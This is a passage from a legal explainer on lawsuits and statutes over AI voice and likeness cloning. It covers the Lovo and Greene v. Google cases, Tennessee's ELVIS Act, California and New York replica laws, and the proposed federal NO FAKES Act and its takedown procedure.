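The actors based their publicity claim on sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which cover advertising and trade. Lovo argued that digital replicas of living people must be lawful because the legislature had passed a separate provision in 2021 on replicas of dead performers. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in a case Lindsay Lohan brought over a video game, that a computer-generated image can count as a "portrait". The legislature therefore didn't need to pass a new provision for the living. He also saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait".

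Giving the voices invented names did not help Lovo either. New York courts dismiss claims over fictional characters who share only some traits with a real person, but the actors alleged that Lovo had copied their whole voices. Oetken thought that letting a company avoid liability by renaming a voice would create a huge loophole.

In New York it was enough, at this stage, that people in the industry swore they recognised the clones and that Lovo had called its copies "practically indistinguishable" from the real voices. The actors did not have to show that their voices were widely known, which *Midler* requires in California.

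The claim nearly failed because of timing. New Yorkers have one year from the first publication to sue, and Lovo had publicised the clones well before May 2023. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Oetken thought this exception fitted a voice clone unusually well because the software keeps producing new speech. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for other claimants. Without the exception, a company that launched a clone quietly could be safe from suit after a year, even if the clone was still producing speech.

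The publicity claim may be narrower than it looks. In a blog post, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, law professor Rebecca Tushnet argues that under New York's cases the product itself cannot count as a use for "trade". On that reading, Lovo's promotional videos might have broken the law even though its sales of the clone did not, and it is unclear how much of the actors' loss comes from the videos. Tushnet adds that New York protects some advertising for lawful products, so if the clone is lawful, the videos might be too. Oetken wrote that Lovo had clearly used the voices commercially, but most of his examples were promotional.

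The consumer protection claim rested on Lovo's promise to give subscribers full commercial rights. If New York law forbids some uses of Lehrman's voice without his consent, subscribers received less than they paid for and could face claims themselves. New York lets competitors sue when they lose business through such deception, and Lehrman and Sage were competing with AI clones of their own voices.

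The contract claim was the simplest. Lovo argued that a few chat messages from anonymous accounts did not form a written contract. Oetken noted that the messages described the recordings, the price and the limits on use, and that a screen name can serve as a signature. He dismissed a separate fraud claim, largely because it repeated the contract claim.

A contract helps only someone who dealt with the company. In *Vacker v. ElevenLabs*, filed in Delaware in 2024, two audiobook narrators alleged that ElevenLabs had used their published recordings to build two of its stock voices. Nobody had asked the narrators for recordings, so they had no Fiverr messages to support a contract claim. The parties settled, so the court never ruled on whether the stock voices infringed the narrators' rights.

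### Does copyright law block claims over a voice?

Companies facing these lawsuits can also argue *copyright preemption*, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state claims that are really copyright claims. If a voice claim is really about copied recordings, the state right of publicity no longer applies, and the company can argue about fair use and licences instead.

Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. David Greene, who hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, says the male host has his voice. Google says it hired a professional actor for the part. Greene sued in a California state court in January 2026 under the common-law right of publicity, section 3344 and two other state-law theories. Google moved the case to federal court in March, arguing that all of his claims were really copyright claims.

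In the federal appeals court that covers California, copyright law preempts a state claim only if the claim's subject matter falls within the subject matter of copyright and the right it asserts is equivalent to one that copyright gives. The claims in two earlier cases were preempted. In *Laws v. Sony*, a singer objected to the use of a sample from her own song. In *Fleet v. CBS*, actors objected to the distribution of a film containing their performances. Each complaint was about a particular recorded performance, and copyright law already governs who may copy those.

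Google could point to the accusation in Greene's complaint that it had trained on "stolen copies" of his voice. But the complaint also alleged that Google had made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means". In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), dated 23 July, Judge Charles Breyer concluded that all four claims concerned the product's output, not its input, because they depended on what listeners hear. He reasoned that a recording can hold a whole performance but never a whole voice, because a voice can always say something new. Google replied that *Midler* involved a human mimic, but Breyer answered that the rule in *Midler* covers imitation by any person or thing.

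This reasoning is consistent with Oetken's. The output claims in New York failed under copyright law because copyright does not protect a voice, and Greene's state claims survived for the same reason. Lovo had also raised preemption, but only in passing, and Oetken addressed it in a footnote.

Breyer's order sent Greene's case back to state court without ruling on Google's motion to dismiss or on whether Google copied or imitated him. Federal judges must resolve any doubt about such a transfer in favour of the state court, which favoured Greene. Google then filed a demurrer, which argues that a complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported in late October that a California judge had overruled the demurrer. The case can go forward, but Greene still has to prove his allegations.

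Greene may have more difficulty under section 3344 than at common law because, after *Midler*, the statute does not cover sound-alikes. He might have to show that the NotebookLM voice comes from his recordings, but the more his claim depends on copied recordings, the more it resembles a copyright claim. Breyer treated the alleged copying as a means of carrying out the imitation, so Greene could still use evidence about training.

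Another federal judge in California had considered the preemption argument in a 2023 case about faces. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued NeoCortext, which makes the face-swapping app Reface. Users could put their own faces onto pictures and clips of celebrities, including Young. Users who had not paid got a watermarked result, which Young called an advertisement for the paid version. NeoCortext arguably had a better preemption argument than Google, because its app contained existing pictures of Young. The judge in *Young v. NeoCortext* still let the case proceed, because Young was objecting to the use of his identity to sell subscriptions. The company also claimed that a swapped face was transformative and therefore free speech. The judge would not accept that at such an early stage, because the swap left much of Young's picture unchanged.

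More rulings on the use of voices to train AI may follow. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI, and both companies have asked federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

### How can anyone prove an imitation?

Lehrman and Sage had little trouble connecting the clones to their recordings, because Lovo had admitted the connection in a letter. The target was also clear in *I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour-long comedy special released in January 2024, which its makers presented as an AI impression of George Carlin, who had died in 2008. His estate sued, and a spokesperson for the podcast behind the special then said that a human had written the script. The two sides settled within months, and the makers agreed to take the special down and not to use Carlin's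 voice or likeness again without permission. The special had opened with a warning that the voice was not Carlin's, so a trial might have tested whether a clear label protects an imitation as free speech.

Greene has neither an admission nor a name to rely on. His lawyers' *Complaint* (Boies Schiller Flexner, 2026) first cites a forensic software company's comparison of his recordings with the voice of the NotebookLM host. The company used four speaker-recognition models, which gave scores between 0.53 and 0.61. Recordings of other NPR hosts scored no higher than 0.35 against the NotebookLM voice. The complaint describes the result as a confidence of 53–60% that Google trained on Greene's voice.

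That description is overstated. The scores appear to be cosine similarities, and a cosine similarity of 0.6 is not a 60% probability. Barrington and colleagues found the same average score for pairs of different people with similar voices, though they used a different network. The comparison with other NPR hosts is more informative because it used the same models, and it suggests that the AI host sounds more like Greene than like a few of his former colleagues. But even a perfect score could not show whether a model was trained on Greene's voice or on that of an actor who sounds like him.

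Coincidence is also more likely than it first appears. If a test wrongly matches one unrelated man in a thousand, about five out of 5,000 male broadcasters would match the NotebookLM host by chance. Greene can answer that nobody searched through thousands of voices to find him, since listeners had named him before the company ran its test. But in a way the listeners did search, because millions of people have used NotebookLM and the ones who spoke up were those who thought the host sounded like somebody they knew of.

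Still, a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote in October 2024 that one host "sounded eerily like" Greene, more than a year before he sued. Another review in the complaint is weaker evidence because it compared the podcast to a "typical NPR explainer", a kind of programme that many presenters make. The complaint also offers audio of the AI host discussing two of Greene's own episodes. Listeners may be led to hear Greene in these clips because the host is covering the same stories he did.

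In a fairer test, people who know Greene's voice would hear unrelated sentences from Greene, the AI host, several similar presenters and the actor Google says it hired, without being told what the test is about. It would also help to run the actor's original recordings through the same four models. If they were much closer to the AI host than Greene's were, Google's account would be much more believable. In *Midler* and *Waits*, the agencies' intent was clear without similarity scores, and Google's training records and its instructions to the actor might likewise settle more than any score.

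### Does accidental resemblance count?

If Google's account is right and the actor simply sounds like Greene, there was no deliberate imitation or knowing use. Neither *Midler* nor section 3344 would then help Greene much, though California's general common-law claim might. New York's statute would also be a poor fit, because it requires use of the claimant's voice, and an actor who naturally sounds like Greene is using their own. Oetken's concern about newcomers to the voice trade arose under trademark law, but it applies here too. A rule against all resemblance would let whoever became famous first keep everyone with a similar voice out of the trade.

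The worry is weaker when the voice is not any real person's. If a developer blends recordings of many speakers into a voice that happens to resemble a stranger's, changing it would not deprive any performer of their living. Once the stranger complains, the developer also knows about the resemblance, so it is harder to call continued use accidental. These points support a duty to adjust a purely synthetic voice after a credible complaint, but not damages for the period before the complaint.

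The dispute over OpenAI's "Sky" voice did not produce a court ruling, but it shows how hard it can be to tell whether a resemblance is deliberate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Scarlett Johansson in 2023 to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT with a voice that many people thought was hers. Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI system. OpenAI said that Sky was another actress's natural voice, and that it had cast her before approaching Johansson. The company nonetheless announced plans to stop using the voice after Johansson called it "eerily similar" to her own, as Yamaguchi recalls in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026).

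The facts look a lot like *Midler*, but if OpenAI had chosen the other actress before Johansson refused, the refusal cannot explain the choice. OpenAI could still have picked the actress because she sounded like Johansson, and Altman's post suggests that he at least welcomed the association. A court would have wanted to see the casting notes. Withdrawing the voice avoided that, but if OpenAI's account is true, it also meant that the actress lost a role even though she had used her natural voice.

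### Who uses the likeness, the developer or the user?

Lovo and Google each chose a voice and built it into a product, so neither can easily argue that the customer made the choice. NeoCortext put pictures of celebrities in its app, but its users picked the celebrity and supplied the new face. Responsibility is harder to assign when a company's users type in the name of the person to be imitated.

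The musician Jason Isbell and several others have brought a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, which makes a music generator (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). Relying on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states, they allege that a user can enter an artist's name and get songs and cover art that evoke that artist. Suno responds that a prompt is the user's act, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres, and that nobody owns a style, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026).

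Suno's point about replacing names would be strong if the resulting songs sounded like the genre in general, but much weaker if they still sounded like Isbell to listeners. The musicians say that even Suno's v6 model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music, imitates artists when users name them. If they can prove that, Breyer's distinction between input and output will matter again, because a licence to train on a recording is not necessarily permission to imitate the singer.

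No judge has yet decided any of this. On 24 November 2026 the musicians filed an amended complaint that added sixteen acts, and the next day the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint". The motion addressed the earlier complaint, which the amended one had replaced, so Suno can make its arguments again.

Oetken wrote that Lovo's subscribers, as well as Lovo itself, could be liable under New York's statute. Tushnet would limit subscribers' liability to their own uses of a voice for advertising or trade. On her view, a shop that used the Kyle Snow voice in a commercial might be liable to Lehrman, but someone who used it to narrate a family video would not be.

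The answer could also greatly change the damages. Greene is asking for statutory damages for every podcast that NotebookLM has generated in the disputed voice, and he alleges there are millions. At section 3344's minimum of $750, one million podcasts would come to $750 million. That sum applies only if each podcast is a separate use by Google. If Google used the voice once, when it built the host into its product, the minimum is $750 in total, and Greene would need to prove his losses or claim a share of Google's profits to recover more.

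The hypothetical headphone advertisement, in which a user uploads an actor's photograph to a general-purpose video model, is harder still. The developer did not choose the actor, supply the photograph or write the script, but it charged for a service that put the actor's face in an advertisement, and it may have been able to recognise that face. Oetken and Breyer did not have to decide whether that counts as "using" a likeness. Some state legislatures have started to write rules for toolmakers rather than wait for the courts.

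## What do US state digital replica laws require?

In March 2024 Tennessee's legislature passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which took effect that July. It added voices to the state's 1984 publicity statute, which was passed mainly because of Elvis Presley's estate, and extended that statute well beyond advertising. California and New York have mostly passed narrower laws about particular situations, such as a performer signing a contract or a company digitally recreating a dead performer.

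### Tennessee's broad property right

The ELVIS Act gives every individual a property right in the use of their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The enacted text, Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the real voice or a simulation. Because the definition includes simulations, Bette Midler could have relied on this statute in Tennessee, rather than the common law, to challenge an imitation of her voice.

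The Act makes a person liable for any of three things:

1. Knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness for advertising, sales or fundraising without prior consent.
2. Publishing, performing, distributing or otherwise making available to the public someone's voice or likeness, knowing that they have not authorised it.
3. Distributing or making available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's" photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not authorised this.

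Tennessee's rule on publication does not mention advertising or sales, so someone who posts a cloned voice for free could be liable there, though probably not under section 3344 or section 51. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's commentary *The ELVIS Act* also concludes that non-commercial deepfakes could lead to liability.

Protection for faces is less certain. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), a copy of the full amended statute, shows that legislators kept an older definition of "likeness" as the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes". A defendant who posted a silent fake video without a commercial purpose could therefore argue that it contains no "likeness".

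The publication rule also covers anyone who "performs" another person's voice. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds*, another law firm's commentary, warns that this may include human imitators such as cover bands. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee* notes that a federal court applied the 1984 statute to lookalikes in a 1993 case brought by Apple Corps, the Beatles' company. A violation is also a misdemeanour, so on this reading Elvis impersonators could be committing a crime. The impersonators could reply that the definition requires a sound "in a medium", which may exclude live singing, and that nobody at a tribute show thinks they are hearing Elvis.

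A successful claimant can recover actual losses and the defendant's profits, and a court can order the defendant to stop and to destroy the copies. There is no minimum award. Only members of the armed forces can get triple damages and legal fees. A record company with an exclusive contract can also sue over its artist's voice, even if it doesn't own the artist's publicity rights.

Each exception applies only "to the extent" that the First Amendment already protects the use. The exceptions cover news, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. A film may also portray people as themselves, unless its makers intend it to pass for an authentic recording and it does. A satirist therefore cannot rely on the word "satire" in the statute alone, and may first have to show that the First Amendment protects the work.

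### When is a toolmaker liable?

Lawyers disagree about how many AI companies the tool rule covers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) thought it was aimed at those responsible for any AI model or platform that lets users generate audio tracks. But the wording the firm quoted referred to "an individual's" voice, while the enacted text refers to "a particular, identifiable individual's". JD Supra's *New Tennessee law* concludes from the enacted wording that the Act probably does not cover general-purpose tools.

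A LoRA add-on that generates one actor's face fits the rule almost perfectly if its maker knows the actor has not agreed. A general-purpose video model doesn't fit, because its main purpose is not to depict any particular person. Voice-cloning services are harder to classify, since their main function is to copy identifiable people, but the person differs from customer to customer. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a survey by Tennessee lawyers, interprets the rule as extending to developers and platforms that supply such services. That interpretation requires "a particular individual" to mean whichever individual the user picks.

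On the narrower reading, the rule mostly affects people who make add-ons, and they may be anonymous and unable to pay damages. The company that hosts the add-on is more practical to sue, because it also makes the tool available. After a credible complaint, it would struggle to deny that it knew.

In 2025, California's legislature passed a milder rule for AI companies, SB 11, which would have required them to warn users that depicting someone without consent could make the user liable. The penalty would have been $25,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, according to LegiScan's *CA SB11* (2025).

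On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed a successor, SB 1111, without the warning requirement. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) specifies that "voice" and "likeness" in section 3344 include a digital replica, which had been unclear. It defines a replica as a "computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. Using a replica with intent to impersonate someone will also count as false impersonation under the state's criminal laws. The Act sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule. Human sound-alikes will still fall under *Midler*.

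### Contracts that replace the performer

A company that wants to clone an actor may already have a signature. The actor may have agreed, in a contract for one job, to let the company simulate their voice for any purpose. California's AB 2602, a 2024 law, makes some of these clauses unenforceable for new performances recorded since the start of 2025. According to the text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause fails only if all of these conditions hold:

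- It allows a replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A vague clause can still stand if the uses fit the rest of the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.
- The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a signed contract, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

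A voice actor with no lawyer or union might record a video game under a contract that lets the studio simulate the actor's voice "in all media". If the studio then used a clone to narrate audiobooks, the clause would probably be unenforceable under AB 2602. It would be enforceable if the contract had named the audiobooks, or if a lawyer had negotiated the same vague words and the pay was clearly stated. The law helps performers who did not understand what they were signing. It does much less for those who understood but needed the job, because it sets no minimum fee and no time limit, so it only partly answers Rothman's worry about performers signing away their identities.

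The law also provides no damages. It prevents the studio from claiming it had permission, but to recover damages, the actor still has to show that the cloning broke another law.

New York has had almost the same rule since January 2025, but New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) requires a replica to be so close to the real voice or likeness that a layperson could not readily tell them apart. A voice clone that everyone recognises but that sounds slightly metallic might therefore count as a replica in California but not in New York.

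New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, gives fashion models stronger protection. Agencies and their clients need a model's written consent to a replica, and the consent must specify the scope, purpose, pay and duration even if the model has a lawyer.

Tennessee's Preventing Deepfake Images Act of 2025 also depends on written consent, but it concerns sexual images. Chambers explains that the agreement must generally be in plain language and describe the depiction, and that consent to making an image is not consent to releasing it. A victim can sue anyone who intentionally discloses the image knowing that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignoring that fact. The remedies include damages for emotional distress or a fixed $150,000, and the victim can sue under a pseudonym. The Act differs greatly from a publicity statute because the victim's face needs no commercial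 value and the fixed sum is 200 times the $750 minimum in section 3344.

### Rights after death

When a company imitates a dead person, the heirs can lose income and may not want a parent shown saying things the parent never said. California had long let heirs sue over advertisements and merchandise that used a dead person's identity. AB 1836, enacted in September 2024, also lets them sue over digital replicas in films, shows and recordings.

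The new right in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), an archived copy of the law, covers a "deceased personality", meaning someone whose identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death. Anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a replica of that person in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without consent owes the heirs $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The exceptions resemble Tennessee's but do not depend on whether the First Amendment protects the use. They include satire, comment and biographical portrayals, unless a portrayal is meant to pass for an authentic recording and does.

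The George Carlin special would have been a good test of AB 1836 if it had come out a year later. The law has no general defence for clearly labelled works, so the special's opening warning that the voice was not Carlin's would not have been enough. The makers would have had to show that an hour of new jokes in his voice was satire or comment.

AB 1836 may also pose a bigger risk to developers of general-purpose models than Tennessee's tool rule does. If a user asks for a new scene with a dead film star, the developer's servers generate the file, and heirs could argue that the developer "produces" the replica. The law does not require the developer to know that the heirs object. However, legislators left in an older sentence that limits liability to acts involving products, services or advertising. Read literally, that sentence would exclude many of the films the new right was meant to cover.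 A court would probably look for another reading, but defendants have reason to argue for the literal one.

New York's section 50-f, which protects the identities of people who have died, took effect in May 2021. Its advertising rule covers anyone whose identity had commercial value, but its replica rule covers only professional actors, singers, dancers and musicians. The replica rule originally applied only when a replica played a fictional character in a scripted work or gave a live musical performance, and the public was likely to think the heirs had approved. A disclaimer in the credits and in any related advertisement was a complete defence.

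New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed the disclaimer defence, so a law that had mainly prevented deception now gives heirs control even when nobody is deceived. It also extended the rule to any audiovisual work or sound recording and deleted the exemption for recordings that merely imitate a voice. However, someone who uses a replica is now liable only if they know that it is one and that the heirs have not authorised it. The amendments took effect on 11 December 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm.

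The amendments also created a takedown duty. A website that displays or sells pictures or videos loses its exemption if it does not remove an unauthorised replica as soon as feasible after the rights holder gives notice. The exemption does not mention sound recordings, so it may not protect a site that offers cloned songs.

How long the rights last varies widely by state. In New York the rights end 40 years after death, and in California they end after 70. Tennessee's rights last for ten years, and then end only if someone proves two years without commercial use. Keeping a recording on sale counts as use, so Elvis's heirs could keep their rights for as long as anyone sells his records. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would extend that state's term to 70 years.

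### Performers who do not exist

An advertiser can avoid publicity law by generating a face or voice that belongs to nobody. New York and California now require ads that do this to carry a disclosure. Viewers can then know that they are not watching a person, and the requirement may make replacing human performers a little less attractive. SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, strongly supported California's version.

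New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know is in their advertisements. The law took effect on 9 June 2026, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is little for a national brand. The law exempts audio advertisements, promotions for films and games that use the performer in the same way, and AI translation of a human performer.

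Newsom signed California's version, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026, and it should also take effect in January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) covers voices as well as faces, but only when the synthetic performer has a prominent role, such as demonstrating the product or narrating the advertisement. It requires a disclosure similar to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". A radio advertisement with an invented narrator will therefore need a disclosure in California but not in New York.

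Enforcement differs as well. New York's law does not expressly let private parties sue. California treats a violation as false advertising. Jablon and Malouf (2026) point out in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* that this may give private litigants a more familiar route to court.

Neither law requires a label on a replica of a recognisable star. The headphone company has to tell viewers that a generated "warm, trustworthy man in his fifties" is synthetic if he looks like nobody in particular, but neither law requires it to disclose that it generated a famous actor's face with paid permission. Viewers are arguably more likely to be misled by the star's apparent endorsement. A California bill on health advertisements, SB 1146, also dealt with replicas, but a committee held it back in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026).

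### One cloned singer in three states

Suppose that in February 2027 a furniture chain clones a singer's voice from her albums without asking her. The clone sings a jingle in an online advertisement that does not show her face or mention her name. She is well known to folk music fans but not to the general public.

| | Singer alive | Singer dead |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Clearly covered. Actual losses and profits, with no minimum | The same claim passes to her heirs. Ten years, then until two years without commercial use |
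| California | Clearly covered. At least $750, plus profits and legal fees | Probably covered, but the wording is uncertain. At least $750, plus profits and legal fees. 70 years |
| New York | Covered if courts follow Oetken's ruling. No minimum, and one year to sue | Covered if she lived in New York when she died. At least $2,000, plus profits. 40 years |

While she is alive, she has a good claim in all three states. The law changed most in California, where before SB 1111 she would probably have had to rely on *Midler*, and the chain could have argued that her voice was not widely known. If the advertisement had run in 2026, she could still argue that section 3344 already covered it, since the official summary of SB 1111 describes the change as a clarification, but a court might not agree.

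After her death, California's law is the most complicated of the three. The kind of common-law claim Midler brought ends at death there, so the heirs need section 3344.1, the statute that AB 1836 amended. Its advertising rule refers only to a "voice", and SB 1111 added replicas to the advertising rule for living people but not to this one. The heirs would argue that "voice" should mean the same in both statutes. The chain would answer that legislators knew how to mention replicas and did not do so here. The heirs could also try a claim under the $10,000 rule, if a furniture jingle counts as an "expressive" recording.

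Heirs suing under New York law avoid this problem because the state's replica rule covers any sound recording or audiovisual work, not just expressive ones. They are also entitled to at least $2,000, a minimum the singer would not have had. But if she lived in Nashville when she died, section 50-f gives her heirs no rights, even if most of the advertisement's audience is in New York.

Heirs in New York have no claim over uses that occur before they register with the state, and heirs in California cannot recover damages for uses before registration. Tennessee's statute has no registration requirement. If the singer had died in 1980, her heirs' rights would have ended in 2020 in New York and would last until 2050 in California, while in Tennessee they could continue for as long as her albums stayed on sale.

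### Have courts tested these laws?

No reported decision appears to have applied the ELVIS Act's new rules. Right of Publicity Roadmap's guide to Tennessee, last updated in March 2025, cites only cases from before the Act, and Chambers' survey of May 2026 cites none that apply it. No court appears to have ruled under AB 2602, AB 1836, New York's contract rule, its amended section 50-f or its advertising disclosure law. SB 1111 and SB 1050 are too new to have produced a ruling. Oetken's decision in the Lovo case discussed the earlier version of section 50-f but did not apply it because both actors were alive.

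Older Tennessee cases offer limited guidance on the ELVIS Act. Federal courts applied the state's 1984 statute only to advertising and promotion, so it did not cover sports broadcasts or creative works. Right of Publicity Roadmap's guide concludes that courts cannot read the new Act that way, so judges will have to decide directly how far the First Amendment limits it. Another federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what users post. Federal courts have assumed that the 1984 statute was an intellectual property law and that Section 230 therefore did not block claims under it. If they treat the ELVIS Act the same way, a platform that knowingly leaves an unauthorised clone online could not use Section 230 as a defence.

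## What would the NO FAKES Act change, and what are the free speech objections?

The NO FAKES Act would give every person one federal right over digital replicas, whichever state they live in. It is still a bill. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the current version, S. 4591, in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended text on 18 June. S. 4591 is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

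### The new right

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica much as California's SB 1111 does, as a highly realistic, computer-generated version of an identifiable person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers works in which the person did not perform or appear, and works in which they did but someone materially altered the fundamental character of their performance or appearance. It excludes human mimics, such as Bette Midler's imitator, and unrealistic images, such as the drawing of the headphone actor as a shop mannequin.

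The right would cover people who aren't famous and fakes that aren't used in advertising. In January 2024, a fake recording of a Baltimore County school principal making racist remarks spread online, and prosecutors later charged the school's athletic director over it. Neither *Midler* nor a typical publicity statute would have helped the principal much, because he was not a professional singer and the recording wasn't used to sell anything. Under the bill, he could claim at least $5,000 from anyone who knowingly posted the fake. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes Coons as wanting the right to protect people "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington".

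People could license the right but not sell it during their lifetime. After death it would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they registered and showed recent authorised public use. Keeping an old recording on sale would count as public use. The right would also cover people who are already dead. The heirs of a singer who died in 1980, for example, would have 90 days from the Act's effective date to register, and could keep renewing until 2050.

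### Who would have to pay?

Making a replica and keeping it private would not break the law. An individual or ordinary company would be liable for making a replica available to the public if they knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that it was unauthorised. A platform that hosts users' uploads would generally be liable only after receiving a valid notice or a court order.

The bill also covers tools, but only if they are primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", have little other commercial use, or are promoted for that purpose. It protects other toolmakers even when their users publish replicas. Like Tennessee's tool rule, the bill would cover a LoRA add-on that copies one actor's face but not a general-purpose video model. The text doesn't support a warning from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that anyone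 in an old photograph could shut down a tool that animates it, because such a tool isn't designed to copy any specifically identified person. The protection for general-purpose tools may help explain why OpenAI endorses the bill.

A successful claimant would receive actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or the following minimum if it is greater:

| Who published the replica | Minimum for each work |
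|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 |

A successful claimant would recover legal fees from the loser, but a successful defendant would recover them only if the claimant had sued in bad faith. Claimants would have three years to sue from when they discovered the replica, or should have discovered it. Labelling the work as AI-generated would not be a defence. Coincidental resemblance would be a defence only if the person resembled is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value, so a developer whose synthetic voice happened to sound like a famous broadcaster could not rely on it.

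If a headphone company posted the invented advertisement, it would owe the actor at least $25,000. The developer of the general-purpose model would owe damages only if it had promoted the model as a way to copy that actor without permission.

### What would happen to state laws?

Supporters want a national standard to replace the state laws that Holland & Knight lawyer Donaldson (2026) calls a patchwork in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except under laws that existed on 2 January 2025. California's AB 1836, which covers dead performers, took effect one day earlier, so it would remain in force, as would Tennessee's ELVIS Act. States could also keep passing laws on sexual and election-related replicas.

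The Act could override some state laws already in force. New York removed the disclaimer defence from its post-mortem statute in December 2025, too late for the exemption. California's SB 1111 is later still, but it mainly concerns advertising and merchandise, which may not count as expressive works. A film studio would therefore have to follow the federal law and also check several state laws.

### Why does it matter that the right is "intellectual property"?

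Section 230, which generally protects websites from liability for what users post, makes an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity laws.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites that had allegedly stolen its pictures. Its suit included a publicity claim based on rights that some of the models had transferred to it. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal law, since websites would otherwise face different rules in every state. Section 230 therefore blocked the state-law publicity claim.

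The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, found that a dating advertisement on Facebook used a security-camera picture of her. The court held, by two votes to one, that the exception includes state publicity law, so Hepp could sue Facebook.

The text of the NO FAKES Act classifies it as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230. Because it would also be a federal law, it would qualify for Section 230's intellectual property exception under either court's reading, and a platform that ignored a valid notice could not use Section 230 as a defence. The outcome of state claims would still depend on the court. For example, a singer suing a platform under the ELVIS Act might succeed under *Hepp* but fail under *CCBill*.

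Cato objects that this would remove the protection that lets platforms host lawful speech without fear of being sued. The bill offers a replacement, a safe harbour that protects only platforms that follow the takedown procedure.

### How would a takedown work?

Suppose the Act is in force and a satirist posts a realistic two-minute video on a video-sharing site. A replica of the headphone actor accepts a lifetime achievement award for endorsements and thanks forty brands. The actor's agent wants the video removed.

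1. On 1 March, the agent sends a written notice to the contact that the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice identifies the actor and the video, and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies. The agent swears to having authority to act for the actor but does not have to provide evidence.
2. The platform removes the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no number of hours. The platform promptly tells both sides and also removes later uploads that match the video's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file.
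3. The satirist sends a counter-notice, which the platform receives on 10 March. It has a physical signature witnessed by a notary, contact details and a short explanation of why the satire exclusion applies. The satirist also agrees to be sued in federal court, and swears to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
4. The platform can leave the video down. If it chooses to restore it, it sends the agent a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days, until 24 March.
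5. If the actor sues, the platform must keep the video down, or remove it again if it is already back. The bill does not say when the video can return.

The bill lets the platform decide whether to restore removed material, although Donaldson describes restoration as automatic if nobody sues within 14 days. This makes the bill's procedure weaker than that of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the copyright law it is modelled on. Under the DMCA, a site normally has to restore the material within 14 business days to keep its protection from a lawsuit by the user.

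Either side would owe at least $25,000 for a knowing, material misrepresentation, which would include failing to consider the relevant questions in good faith. If the agent never considered whether the video was satire, the satirist could claim $25,000, or actual losses and legal costs if those were higher. The satirist would run a similar risk by sending a careless counter-notice.

### Would platforms remove too much?

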